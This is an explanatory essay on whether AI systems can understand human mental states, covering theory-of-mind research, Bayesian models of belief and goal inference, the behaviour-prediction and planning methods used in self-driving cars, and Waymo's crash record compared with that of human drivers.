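# Can AI systems understand human concepts and mental states well enough to anticipate how people think?

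## What does it mean to understand another mind?

A pedestrian walks up to the kerb looking at her phone, and the driver of an approaching car has to judge what she will do next. He can see where she is standing, which way she is facing and how fast she was walking, but to decide whether to brake he has to guess whether she means to cross and whether she knows a car is coming. People make such guesses all day, mostly without noticing, and psychologists have studied how they do it since the late 1970s. The same question now arises about AI systems, because they drive among pedestrians and talk with people who leave a great deal unsaid.

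A mental state is something in a mind that helps explain behaviour, such as a belief, a desire, an intention or an emotion. Theory of mind is the ability to attribute mental states to others and to use them to explain and predict what they do. The driver uses it when he thinks "she hasn't seen me". Much of what he needs to work out is her intent, meaning what she is trying to achieve, which may differ from what she literally says or does. For example, she may have come to the kerb to hail a taxi rather than to cross. He will often rely on intuition, a quick judgement made without deliberate reasoning, and brake before he can say why. He also relies on concepts, which are mental categories, such as "chair" or "promise", that let him recognise cases, draw inferences and handle new examples. If he has the concept of a distracted person, he can apply it to a man struggling with a paper map without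 being taught to.

### The false-belief task

Premack and Woodruff (1978) introduced the term "theory of mind" in a study of a chimpanzee, using it to mean attributing mental states to oneself and others. They called this a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly and because inferences about them can be used to predict what others will do. Their subject, Sarah, was fourteen years old and had spent most of her life in laboratory training. They showed her thirty-second videotapes of a human actor in a cage struggling to reach bananas that hung too high, lay too far outside the bars, or were blocked by a box. The trainer paused each tape near its end, gave Sarah two photographs, one of which showed a solution, and left the room to avoid giving the answer away. She chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials. All three errors came on one problem, in which the actor had to unload cement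 blocks from the box before moving it.

Sarah's choices made sense if she understood what the actor wanted, but Premack and Woodruff admitted that this experiment could not settle the matter. Sarah had climbed and reached for things all her life, so she might have picked whichever photograph completed a familiar sequence, without considering anyone's purpose. They answered that association works well in familiar situations but fails in new ones, where an animal needs something like a theory to form an expectation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997), in its 2021 revision, still describes this difficulty as a "logical problem" for the whole field, because it is always possible to explain a subject's success without referring to mental states.

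A good test therefore needs a case in which the facts and the other person's belief would lead an observer to predict different actions. If someone knows where her keys are, an observer can predict where she will look from the location of the keys alone. If she is wrong about where they are, an observer who considers only the facts will predict the wrong action. As Bloom and German (2000) explain the reasoning, a correct prediction in such a case would show that the observer understands that her mental state, rather than the state of the world, causes her action.

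Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner built an experiment on this idea in 1983. In their story, a boy called Maxi has chocolate in one cupboard, and while he is away his mother moves it to another. The experimenter asked each child where Maxi would look when he came back. None of the children between three and four gave the right answer.

The best-known version comes from *Does the autistic child have a "theory of mind"?* (Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith, 1985), which simplified the story and acted it out with two dolls.

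1. The experimenter introduces Sally and Anne and checks that the child can tell which doll is which.
2. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves.
3. Anne takes the marble out and hides it in her own box.
4. Sally returns, and the experimenter asks: "Where will Sally look for her marble?"
5. Two control questions check that the child knows where the marble really is and remembers where it was in the beginning.

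A child who points to the basket passes. The experimenter then repeated the story with the marble ending up in his pocket, which gave the child a third place to point to. Of 27 typically developing preschoolers, who averaged about four and a half years old, 23 passed both times. So did 12 of 14 children with Down's syndrome, but only 4 of 20 autistic children. Every child answered the control questions correctly, and the 16 autistic children who failed all pointed to where the marble really was. Baron-Cohen and colleagues concluded that autistic children as a group do not use a theory of mind. That interpretation is still disputed, and some critics object to describing autism as a deficit of this kind at all.

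The false-belief task has become the standard measure of theory of mind, but it measures it only indirectly. Bloom and German point out that a child who knows beliefs can be false may still fail, because the task also requires following two characters, realising that Sally could not have seen the switch, and remembering two locations. Later experiments without language seem to show that infants of 13 and 15 months expect people to act on false beliefs, years before children can pass the spoken version. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some psychologists infer that the concept of belief is present from the start and that the spoken task mostly measures memory, language and self-control. Others propose two systems, an early one that is fast and limited and a later one that handles beliefs themselves. Critics also complain that the child only watches the story, so passing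 is weak evidence of how often, or how well, the child uses the ability when dealing with people.

### Theory or simulation

Psychologists and philosophers have two main accounts of how people understand other minds. In the first, people apply mostly unspoken knowledge of how minds work to the case in front of them. They represent what someone believes and wants, and they know that people tend to do what they believe will get them what they want. The driver at the kerb might use the generalisation that people absorbed in a screen miss what is going on around them. Supporters of this account disagree about where the knowledge comes from. Some think it is innate, a product of evolution, and others think each child works it out from evidence, much as a scientist would.

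On the rival account, people use their own minds as a model of the other person's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) gives the example of a chess player who wants to know what her opponent will do. She imagines being in the opponent's position, with the opponent's goals and beliefs, decides what she would do, and attributes that decision to the opponent. She doesn't need general facts about chess players to do this. Similarly, the driver might imagine walking along while looking at a phone, and notice how little of the road he would see.

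The two accounts predict different mistakes. Simulation should work best between people who are alike. Premack and Woodruff, who called simulation "empathy", proposed testing for it by varying the actor. If it made no difference to Sarah who the actor was, she was probably just choosing what she would do herself. A driver who simulates a six-year-old as if she were an adult, for example, will badly misjudge when she is going to run. He can correct for her age, but only if he knows what six-year-olds know, and Premack and Woodruff doubted that anyone could tell this corrected simulation apart from a theory. Many researchers now accept a mixture of the two. Some cases need no simulation. Anyone who knows that Jimmy is happy whenever he finds a dollar, and that he has just found one, can conclude that he is happy.

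If people anticipate one another mainly by simulation, an AI system that makes decisions very differently from a human starts at a disadvantage. If they do it mainly by theory, the system needs the right knowledge and a way to apply it, and its own workings matter much less.

### Inferring beliefs and goals from actions

Cognitive scientists have modeled this ability mathematically, and the mathematics is compatible with either account. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) started from the observation that a person with a goal and some beliefs about the world picks actions that will reach the goal efficiently. An observer has to work backward from the actions to the goal that would have produced them.

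Their first model inferred only goals and assumed that the person knew everything relevant about her surroundings. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011), in *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, added beliefs, and their example shows why that makes the problem harder. Harold walks across campus on a Sunday and finds the library locked. Perhaps he wanted a book and wrongly believed that the library was open. Perhaps he was nearly sure it was closed but needed the book so badly that he went anyway. If he is carrying a book due back tomorrow, he may have known that it was closed and come for the return box. One action fits many combinations of belief and desire, and the observer has to weigh them against each other. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, does the weighing:

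P(goal, belief | action) ∝ P(action | goal, belief) × P(goal, belief)

The last term is the prior, the probability of that combination of goal and belief before the person did anything. The middle term is the likelihood, the probability that someone with that goal and belief would act as she did. The result on the left is the posterior. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the observer multiplies the two terms for every combination and then scales the products to add up to 1. The likelihood depends on the assumption that people are roughly rational. In these models, a person usually takes the action with the best expected outcome but sometimes takes a worse one, and a single number sets how often that happens.

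In the pedestrian example, suppose that 30 per cent of people on this stretch of pavement mean to cross (the figures here are invented). People who mean to cross step up to the kerb with probability 0.8, and the others with probability 0.2. The probability that someone means to cross and steps up is then 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, and the probability that someone does not mean to cross but steps up is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. So once the woman steps up to the kerb, the probability that she means to cross rises from 0.3 to 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14), or about 0.63.

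Whether she walks in front of the car depends also on what she has seen. Say that a person who means to cross steps out with probability 0.9 if she has not seen the car and 0.1 if she has, that a person who does not mean to cross never steps out, and that her intention has no bearing on whether she has seen the car. The driver then averages over what he does not know:

risk = P(means to cross) × [P(seen) × 0.1 + P(not seen) × 0.9]

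If the chance that she has seen the car is 0.5, the risk is 0.63 × 0.5, or about 0.32. If she is on her phone and the chance is only 0.1, the risk is 0.63 × 0.82, or about 0.52. Seeing the phone changes only the driver's estimate of what she knows, not his estimate of where she wants to go, and this raises the risk by almost two-thirds.

The driver can also infer what she knows from what she does. If there is an even chance that she has seen the car, and she stops at the kerb and waits, the probability that she has seen it rises from 0.5 to about 0.68, since people who have seen a car tend to wait for it. If he then notices a friend waving to her from the far side, and becomes certain that she wants to cross, it rises to 0.9, because he can no longer explain her waiting by supposing that she doesn't want to cross. Her goal and her knowledge were independent before she acted, but once she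 has stopped, evidence about one is also evidence about the other.

In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) tested whether people's judgements follow this pattern. They added two terms to the formula, one for what a person can see from where she stands, which would cover the phone, and another for how seeing changes belief. Participants watched an animated student leave his office to find lunch. He could see a Korean food truck but walked past it, looked round the corner of a building, found a Lebanese truck there, and turned back to the Korean one. Participants concluded that he liked Mexican food best and had expected to find the Mexican truck round the corner, although no Mexican truck appeared in the scene. The model produced the same result. Over 73 such scenarios, its estimates correlated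 with the average judgement of 16 participants at 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs, where 1 would be perfect agreement. For a version in which the student already knew where every truck stood, the correlations were 0.72 for desires and about zero for beliefs.

A simpler model without mental states used only weights linking the direction of the student's movement to people's ratings. It matched the full model on beliefs, with a correlation of 0.77, but fell to 0.62 on desires. In a second experiment, participants had to work out where hidden food carts stood from the way someone searched for them. There the simpler model scored 0.61 against the full model's 0.91, even though the researchers had fitted its weights afresh. The 2009 study found a similar split. When people judged, after the fact, what a moving figure had been heading for, a rule based on its latest movement correlated with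 their answers at 0.91, close to the best model's 0.95. When they had to predict its route from a new starting point, an extended version of the rule dropped to 0.54, while a model that inferred the figure's goals and stops along the way reached 0.96. Surface cues seem to be able to help an observer a great deal in situations like those they have already met. However, these studies used simple grid worlds and a few dozen participants, and Baker and colleagues left five scenarios out of their 2017 analysis because no rational walker would have taken those paths, though real pedestrians quite often do.

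### Predicting, representing, grasping

"Understanding another mind" can therefore refer to at least three achievements, and a system may have one without the others.

The most modest kind of understanding is predicting behaviour. If a camera recorded ten thousand people at the kerb, the recordings might show that 52 in every 100 phone users who walked up to the kerb stepped out in front of a car. This would give the driver the same number as the calculation above, without reference to what anyone wanted or saw. Learned behaviour prediction forecasts what people will do from patterns in recorded behaviour, with no mental states written into the system. It is a serious option for driving systems. It may fail in unfamiliar cases, such as a woman walking backwards while she films her friends, though a large enough record may contain something close to that too.

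A system may also represent the mental states behind the behaviour. The food-truck model, for example, has separate quantities for what the student wants and what he believes, and it derives his path from them. A part of a system that works this way is a mind model. Engineers can build one by hand, as Baker and colleagues did. A system that learns from data might also come to track beliefs and goals internally without anyone planning it, but we couldn't tell whether it had from its correct predictions alone.

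A model can represent a person's desires without grasping the concepts involved. The food-truck model stores the student's desire as one number per truck, and the researchers supplied the list of trucks and parking spots. It does not represent hunger, lunch, or what would change if he had promised to meet a friend at the Lebanese truck. A person who has the concept of a promise can tell that he may now go there despite his tastes, that he will owe an apology if he doesn't, and that a nod could have been enough to commit him. Having a concept does not guarantee good predictions either, since many people know what betrayal is and still fail to anticipate it. Whether a system whose behaviour showed all these abilities would understand anyone is a separate and older dispute.

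Anyone can check what the food-truck model represents by reading its equations. Language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, can't be checked this way because of how companies build them. A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers or more. Developers train it on an enormous amount of text, split into words and pieces of words. At each point, the network assigns a probability to every possible next piece, and the training program adjusts the numbers so that the piece that actually came next would have been a little more probable. After trillions of these adjustments, the network can continue almost any text plausibly. Developers then train it further, on examples of instructions with good answers and on ratings of its own replies, until it reliably does what users ask. For reasoning models, which write out intermediate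 steps before they answer, they add practice on problems with checkable solutions and reward the attempts that reach a correct answer. No one has to write in a variable for what a person believes at any stage. But much of the text is about people who believe things, and a network will predict the next word of "Sally comes back and looks for her marble in the" better if it gives "basket" a high probability. It could do this by tracking what Sally saw, or because the story appeared many times in its training text.

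## Must a self-driving car model human minds?

On 14 February 2016 a Google self-driving car in Mountain View, California, tried to pass a city bus and hit it while moving back into its lane. The car was travelling at 2 miles an hour and nobody was hurt. Google accepted fault, announced changes to its software, and blamed the collision on mistaken assumptions. Its test driver was watching the bus in the mirror and expected it to slow or stop, and the bus driver probably assumed the car would stay put.

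Samuel Anthony, a researcher in Harvard's Vision Sciences Lab, argued in Slate's *The Trollable Self-Driving Car* that new software might not be enough, because the car had failed to work out what the bus driver was thinking. He wrote that theory of mind was probably the biggest difference in ability between self-driving cars and people. Drivers constantly judge whether a pedestrian is about to jaywalk or whether another driver seems drunk, and he expected cars to lack this ability for years. He also thought people would exploit this weakness, for instance by sticking a foot into the road to trigger an emergency stop, an example he said he had invented.

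The collision is weak evidence for his view because the test driver, who had a theory of mind and could see the bus well, made the same wrong prediction as the car.

Perceptive Automata, a start-up backed by Toyota and Hyundai, tried to give self-driving cars the ability to anticipate people by training software on human guesses about what others on the road would do. According to Axios' *Self-driving cars need to be better mind readers* (2019), its researchers collected recordings of vehicles meeting pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers, and blurred or covered part of each image. They asked groups of people what the person in the image was about to do, repeated this hundreds of thousands of times, and trained models to interpret scenes as those people had, including where they disagreed. A model trained this way learns what onlookers expect a pedestrian to do, which is not always what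 the pedestrian does. Elizabeth Walshe, a cognitive neuroscientist who studies driving, objected that cars built on human judgement could be prone to human mistakes.

The psychologist Ira Hyman has since restated the claim in *Mindreading, Driving, and Limitations for Self-Driving Cars* (Psychology Today, 2026). He argues that a city differs from an obstacle course because many of the obstacles have goals, and that a driver who works out what people are trying to do can predict what they will do next.

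### Where the argument can fail

Put together, the reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. To drive safely among people, a car has to anticipate what they will do.
2. What people do depends on what they believe, want and intend.
3. A car therefore has to work out what people believe, want and intend.
4. Self-driving cars can't do this, so they can't drive safely among people.

Behaviour depends on mental states, but a car may not have to infer them, because they often have visible signs. *Processing of complex traffic scenes for effective steering and collision avoidance* (Wann, 2024) gives the example of a cyclist who looks behind her. Experienced drivers take this as a sign that she is about to move across the lane, and a car could learn to predict the move from the glance alone. Wann, who studies how people steer and avoid collisions, thinks cars need a "theory of road users" based on observable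 patterns like this one. But his guidelines link the visible signs to mental states such as "distracted", "hurried" and "over-confident". If a car's software used those labels to forecast behaviour, it would have a simple model of minds.

A car can also make up for poor anticipation with caution. If it slowed to walking pace whenever somebody stood near the kerb, it would rarely hurt anyone, but few people would want to ride in it or drive behind it. Anthony's account of what self-driving cars can't do is about the cars of 2016, and newer cars work differently.

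Much also depends on what "driving like a human" means. It can mean reaching a destination without harming anyone, driving so that people can see what the car is about to do, or doing what a human driver would do in the same situation, mistakes included. These goals can conflict. If a car reacted half a second faster than any person could, it would be safer than a human driver but would imitate one less accurately.

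### Predicting people from recordings

Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, outlined its current system in late 2025. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes these steps:

1. A sensor encoder combines readings from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It divides the scene into objects, such as cars and pedestrians, and produces a set of numbers describing them.
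2. A vision-language model, which handles images as well as text, interprets the camera's view as a whole. Waymo trained it using Google's Gemini and relies on it for rare situations. If a vehicle is on fire ahead but the lane beside it is clear, this model can prompt the car to turn around.
3. A decoder takes the output of both, forecasts what other road users will do, and generates a path for the car.
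4. A separate validation layer checks the path.

In early self-driving systems, programmers decided what to record about each object, such as a car's speed and whether its turn signal was on. Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov doubts that anyone could write a sufficient list. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* explains that Waymo's system instead learns what to record through training. The decoder predicts what happened in recorded driving, and Waymo uses the prediction errors to adjust the decoder, the encoder and the vision-language model. If the angle of a pedestrian's head helps to predict the right action, the numbers describing her should come to reflect it. Waymo then improves the system by trial and error in simulation, rewarding good driving and penalising bad. Its competitors Tesla and Wayve also train their networks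 end to end.

This is learned behaviour prediction. No part of the published design represents what a pedestrian knows or wants, although the network may have learned to track something like her attention. The vision-language model makes this harder to rule out, since Gemini has learned from a great deal of text about people's thoughts and plans. Still, nobody had to build a model of minds for the car to drive. Crash records are needed to judge whether it drives safely enough.

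One weakness of the approach is that people's movements depend partly on what the car does. Markkula, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining human interactions on the road by large-scale integration*, criticise much prediction research for treating these movements as if the car had no effect on them. Waymo's training in simulation may reduce the problem, because it rewards or penalises the car for the results of its own actions.

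### The freezing robot

Robots that ignore their own influence on people can get stuck, which Trautman and Krause (2010) called the "freezing robot" problem in *Unfreezing the robot*. For example, a robot crossing a busy cafeteria might predict each person's path separately and, since each prediction is uncertain, mark out an area where that person might be. The further ahead the robot looks, the larger these areas become. In a dense enough crowd they cover the whole room, so every route seems unsafe and the robot stops or takes a long and sometimes dangerous detour.

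Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, showed that even perfect prediction of each person's path would not be enough for a robot to navigate a dense crowd well. Suppose three friends are walking toward the robot shoulder to shoulder, and it predicts exactly where each of them is heading. It plans a route around all three because there is no gap between them. A person would probably keep going, because the friends would move apart. People in crowds make room for one another, and a robot that predicts their paths one by one can't take this into account.

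Trautman's solution was to predict everyone's path together, including the robot's, and to favour combinations in which people and robot make room for one another. He tested it in 488 runs in a Caltech dining hall at peak hours. In crowds of nearly one person per square metre, his best version performed about as well as people steering the robot by remote control. A planner without this cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. The best version represented where people might be going, which is a small part of modelling a mind, but not what they believed.

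Cars face a similar problem when they merge into traffic. A car that treats other vehicles as moving obstacles will tend to wait for a gap, even where a driver would happily slow down to let it in. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, gave the car a model of how the other driver would respond. They first inferred a reward function for human drivers, a formula that scores possible manoeuvres by how well they serve what a driver seems to want. The technique, inverse reinforcement learning, works backward from actions to preferences, much as Baker and colleagues' models of goals do. The car then chooses its own moves in two stages:

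driver's response = the u_H that maximises R_H(x, u_R, u_H)

car's plan = the u_R that maximises R_R(x, u_R, driver's response to u_R)

Here x is the current state of the road, u_R and u_H are the moves of the robot car and the human driver, and R_R and R_H are their reward functions. For each plan it considers, the car calculates how the driver would respond, and it picks the plan with the best result given that response.

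Sadigh and colleagues found that the car merged behind a driver when it modelled her as a moving obstacle, but merged in front of her when it used their method, because it predicted that she would brake. At an intersection, it backed up slightly to get the other driver to go first, although nobody had programmed that as a signal. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018) describes a later version in which the car estimated a driver's style or attentiveness while driving. It would inch into an intersection and use the driver's reaction to help decide whether it could go.

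A system like this models the driver's mind, because it represents what she wants, but it leaves out false beliefs. Its equations assume that she responds to what the car will actually do, as if she could foresee it. In Mountain View, the bus driver seems to have expected something else, and the car was wrong about him too. *Modelling communication-enabled traffic interactions* argues more generally that simple rational models can't account for how people deal with one another in traffic, and that researchers need models in which road users influence each other.

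Inching forward and backing up also help people tell what the car will do. *Social Interaction-Aware Dynamical Models and Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), a research review by Crosato, Tian and colleagues, reports that pedestrians feel comfortable and quickly start to cross when a car slows early and brakes lightly. Harsh braking makes them back away, and a car that creeps toward them while yielding can confuse them. Engineers could program a car to drive according to these findings without having it model anyone's mind.

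The review also reports that pedestrians tend to rely on a car's distance more than on how soon it will arrive, so with the same time to spare, more of them cross in front of faster cars. A car four seconds away is about 33 metres off at 30 km/h and 67 metres off at 60 km/h, so the faster car looks safer. A system trained on enough crossings could learn to predict this behaviour without representing the mistaken belief behind it.

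In other encounters, drivers have to negotiate. On a street too narrow for two cars, they take turns by local convention, often signalling with a wave or by slowing slightly, and a moment's hesitation can change who goes first. Wann doubts that human drivers will give way to a car with nobody in it. He also doesn't want engineers to solve this by making the cars pushier, because that would copy the habits of impatient drivers.

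### Simulating human road users

Researchers who want to explain how people behave in traffic have built fuller mind models. Markkula and colleagues began with five known behaviours of drivers and pedestrians. Drivers speed up when they refuse to give way, and they brake harder than necessary to invite someone to cross. Pedestrians start crossing before a yielding car has stopped. They also hesitate before crossing in front of a car, which the researchers counted as two behaviours, depending on whether the car was yielding. The team then added psychological mechanisms to a simple model to find out which ones were needed to explain these behaviours.

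The simplest version looked half a second ahead and chose whichever action promised the best result. It reproduced early crossing and hesitation in front of yielding cars, but none of the other three. The researchers then added a theory of mind, in the form of an estimate of what the other person would do:

value of an action = Σ P(other's behaviour | action) × value of the action given that behaviour

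The model weighs two possibilities, that the other person goes first or that she waits, and can estimate their probabilities by working out which choice would be better for her. Some versions with this addition also hesitated in front of cars that were not yielding, but none braked early to invite a pedestrian across. The simulated driver looked only half a second ahead, so its calculations never showed that braking harder would change what the pedestrian did. When the researchers extended the time horizon, it began to brake early and to speed up modestly when refusing to give way. They also had to make the model's perception noisy to reproduce all five behaviours in one model.

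The researchers then compared the model's predictions with two sets of data to which they had not fitted it, although they had excluded versions that tended to get stuck at a standstill. In virtual reality, 60 people made 7,200 decisions about crossing between approaching cars. Only versions of the model that interpreted noisy perception by Bayes' rule and accumulated evidence before acting predicted the two moments when people typically crossed, early in the gap or once a yielding car had almost stopped. In another experiment, 32 pairs of people met as driver and pedestrian 1,280 times, and the model predicted well how the situation affected who went first.

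This is good evidence that a model with a theory of mind can reproduce how people negotiate a crossing, but it doesn't prove that people do it this way. Markkula and colleagues acknowledge that the brain might instead use rules linking perception to movement, perhaps with no internal representation, although they expect such rules would have to be just as complicated. They also warn that models trained to match recorded paths won't necessarily interact as people do.

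The Reference Driver, or ReD, is a model of what people do in an emergency. Researchers at Delft University of Technology and Waymo developed it together and presented it in *Nature Communications*: Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2026), in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*. Active inference is a theory from neuroscience which holds that living things perceive and act so as to keep surprise low over time. Surprise here means a departure from what a creature expects and prefers. A fish expects and prefers to be in water, and a driver expects and prefers to keep up her speed, stay in her lane and not hit anything. The model scores each possible plan by its expected free energy, which is roughly the surprise it is likely to bring:

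expected free energy = −(pragmatic value + epistemic value)

Pragmatic value measures how well a plan satisfies the driver's preferences, and epistemic value measures how much useful information it would provide. The model searches for the plan with the lowest total.

In one simulation, the driver is following another car at 15 metres a second, 1.5 seconds behind, when the car in front brakes hard. The model holds its belief about that car as a collection of guesses at its position and speed. At every step it moves the guesses forward in time and corrects them by Bayes' rule in the light of what the driver sees. But people can't see speed directly. They see the image of the other car growing, an effect called looming, and they miss it if it is too slow. For a car of width w at distance d, closing at speed v:

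looming ≈ w × v / d²

When a car 1.8 metres wide is getting closer at 2 metres a second, its apparent width grows by 0.009 radians a second from 20 metres away but only by about 0.002 from 40 metres, so a driver further back will notice the braking later. In the simulation, noticing it takes 0.6 seconds. The model then generates many possible futures for the car in front, and a collision now appears likely. The model drops its old plan and searches for a new one only when accumulated surprise passes a threshold, which takes another 0.6 seconds. Moving a foot from the accelerator to the brake takes the last 0.2 seconds, so the simulated driver starts to slow down 1.4 seconds after the car in front did.

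Schumann and colleagues compared the model with people in three kinds of emergency.

| Emergency | Human data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The car in front brakes | Earlier studies of response times and braking | The model reacted later when the gap was longer and braked harder when the danger was greater, as people do |
| An oncoming car enters the driver's lane | 21 or 22 simulator drives for each of three angles | At the middle angle most people crashed, and so did the model, in 82 per cent of runs; it missed a trend in steering times |
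| A car turns right on red without giving way | 26 first encounters for each of two versions | Both mostly avoided the car if it had first stopped at the line and often hit it if it had not; median reaction times generally differed by no more than 0.2 seconds |

The researchers set the model's parameters by hand to match people in the first two emergencies, then left them unchanged for the turning car. The model still matched people closely there, which is the best evidence that it captures something general. Active inference may contribute less to this success than the name suggests. Removing epistemic value made almost no difference in these tests, and Schumann and colleagues concede that without it the model resembles a standard engineering method for planning under uncertainty.

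Making the model less humanlike often made it safer. When the researchers removed the gradual build-up of surprise, the model avoided every collision with the turning car that had not stopped. Removing the assumption that others will follow the rules worked nearly as well, because the model no longer waited for the other car to give way. But that assumption is useful in ordinary traffic, where a driver who prepared for everything others could physically do would be far too cautious.

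The simulated driver also has no theory of mind, meaning that it doesn't represent what the other driver believes or wants. It predicts the other car's movement from physics and a few traffic rules, and assumes that its own actions won't affect the other driver. It still avoided and caused crashes much as people did, which suggests that drivers may not need to model minds in the last seconds before a collision. But drivers respond to each other when they merge or negotiate a narrow street, and Schumann and colleagues say that the model would need to be extended to cover such interactions. The one learned prediction model they tested, ADAPT from 2023, was no better at imitating people. It matched human behaviour poorly when the oncoming car entered the lane, probably in part because its training data contained few emergencies.

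Waymo uses ReD to judge how well its cars avoid crashes and doesn't describe it as part of what drives them. Schumann and colleagues likewise say they set out to represent human drivers rather than to design a vehicle controller. An earlier Waymo model, NIEON (short for "Non-Impaired driver with Eyes ON the conflict"), estimated when an attentive person would react. ReD also simulates what the person would do next, so Waymo can put it in the same emergency as one of its cars and compare the results. Waymo calls this simulated driver "careful and competent". It is never distracted, whereas about a tenth of the people who met the turning car that had not stopped crashed without visibly reacting. But the standard is easy to beat in some emergencies, because even a careful and competent driver can hit an oncoming car four times out of five.

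## What does the record of driverless cars show?

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles on public roads with nobody at the wheel. Their published design includes no model of people's minds, so their record is a large test of whether a car can drive safely without one. They had about 182 crashes in which someone reported an injury. Waymo estimates that human drivers would have had about 1,023 over the same distance in the same areas.

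### Crash rates

Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 per cent lower than the 3.77 for human drivers. For crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, the rates were 0.01 for Waymo and 0.21 for human drivers. Waymo's figures include crashes that were other people's fault and injuries to people outside its cars.

A fair comparison is hard to make. Companies must report even minor crashes of driverless cars to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, while human drivers often report nothing. Waymo therefore builds the human figure in steps:

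1. It starts from police records of crashes, and estimates of miles driven, in the counties where its cars operate. It leaves out freeways.
2. It divides the number of vehicles in crashes, rather than the number of crashes, by the miles driven. A collision between two human drivers therefore counts twice, once for each of them.
3. It raises the rate of injury crashes, because NHTSA estimates that 32 per cent of them never reach the police.
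4. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

Without the correction for unreported crashes, the human rate would be about 2.6, still almost four times Waymo's. The choice of city makes a bigger difference. The human rate ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco, while Waymo's stays between 0.52 and 0.86. As a result, Waymo's rate is 90 per cent lower than the human rate in San Francisco but only 65 per cent lower in Los Angeles.

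The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, compared Waymo's cars with human drivers using federal crash data from 2021 to 2024. According to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), the institute left out the minor collisions that human drivers seldom report. Over about 50 million miles, it found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo did slightly worse than human drivers in Austin, where the company was still testing and had driven few miles. By June 2026, Waymo's own figures for Austin were 0.52 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.25 for human drivers. The institute also found that a larger share of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark. This is surprising because lidar and radar don't need light, but robotaxis may do more of their driving at night.

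Both comparisons measure Waymo against the average driver, who is sometimes drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. An attentive driver would be a tougher standard, but that driver's crash rate is hard to estimate because nobody has good figures for how many miles people drive sober and alert. If, hypothetically, half of all injury crashes would disappear if everyone paid attention, the human rate would fall to about 1.9, nearly three times Waymo's.

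Newer vehicles don't seem to explain the gap either. Waymo and the reinsurance company Swiss Re studied insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo had 92 per cent fewer claims for bodily injury than drivers in general, and 90 per cent fewer than drivers of recent models.

Two other limits are harder to overcome. Waymo says its cars haven't driven enough miles to compare deaths separately. It also publishes its mileage voluntarily, and nobody can run the same comparison for a company that doesn't.

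### Other people's mistakes

Waymo's results differ a good deal between types of crash.

| Injury crashes | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| With another vehicle at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |

The intersection figure suggests that the cars make few mistakes and also avoid other people's. When one driver runs a red light and hits another, the human benchmark counts both vehicles, although only one driver was at fault. So a car that never broke a rule, but was only average at avoiding people who do, would still have roughly half as many of these crashes as a human driver, whereas Waymo's cars had about 4 per cent as many.

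Front-to-rear crashes fell by about half, as we would expect if Waymo's cars hardly ever ran into the vehicle in front, while other drivers ran into them about as often as they run into each other. The calculation is rough, because two drivers can share the blame and some crashes involve more than two vehicles. But a simulation study by Waymo found a similar pattern. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with Waymo's system. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 per cent of crashes when it replaced the other driver.

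To avoid someone who runs a red light, a car has to predict where that person is heading, but it may not have to predict very far ahead. Waymo's cars have sensors covering all directions, are never distracted by a phone and are programmed to keep to the speed limit, so they should have more time to brake than most people. Even with 93 per cent fewer pedestrian injuries, they could still be worse than a human driver at predicting who is about to step off the kerb.

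Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones* (2026) reports that a driverless car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, in January 2026, causing minor injuries. A good driver slows down near a school because she expects children before she sees any. Federal investigators are still examining the crash, and their findings may help show whether the car did something similar.

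### When people direct the traffic

Most of the cars' other known failures injured nobody, so injury statistics leave them out. Several happened where police officers or road crews had temporarily replaced the usual rules with their own. In November 2026, for example, a Waymo on a California freeway came up behind a rolling roadblock, in which patrol cars with their lights on weave slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back, perhaps so that someone can clear debris ahead. The Waymo tried to overtake. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, writes that it drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked its way.

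Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, describes meeting his first rolling roadblock soon after he moved to California. He had no idea what it was, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police because he could tell from their driving that they didn't want anyone to pass. The Waymo did not infer this, or did not act on it, and of all the failures this one looks most like a misreading of intent. But a simple rule against passing a police car that is weaving across the road with its lights on would also have kept the Waymo behind the police.

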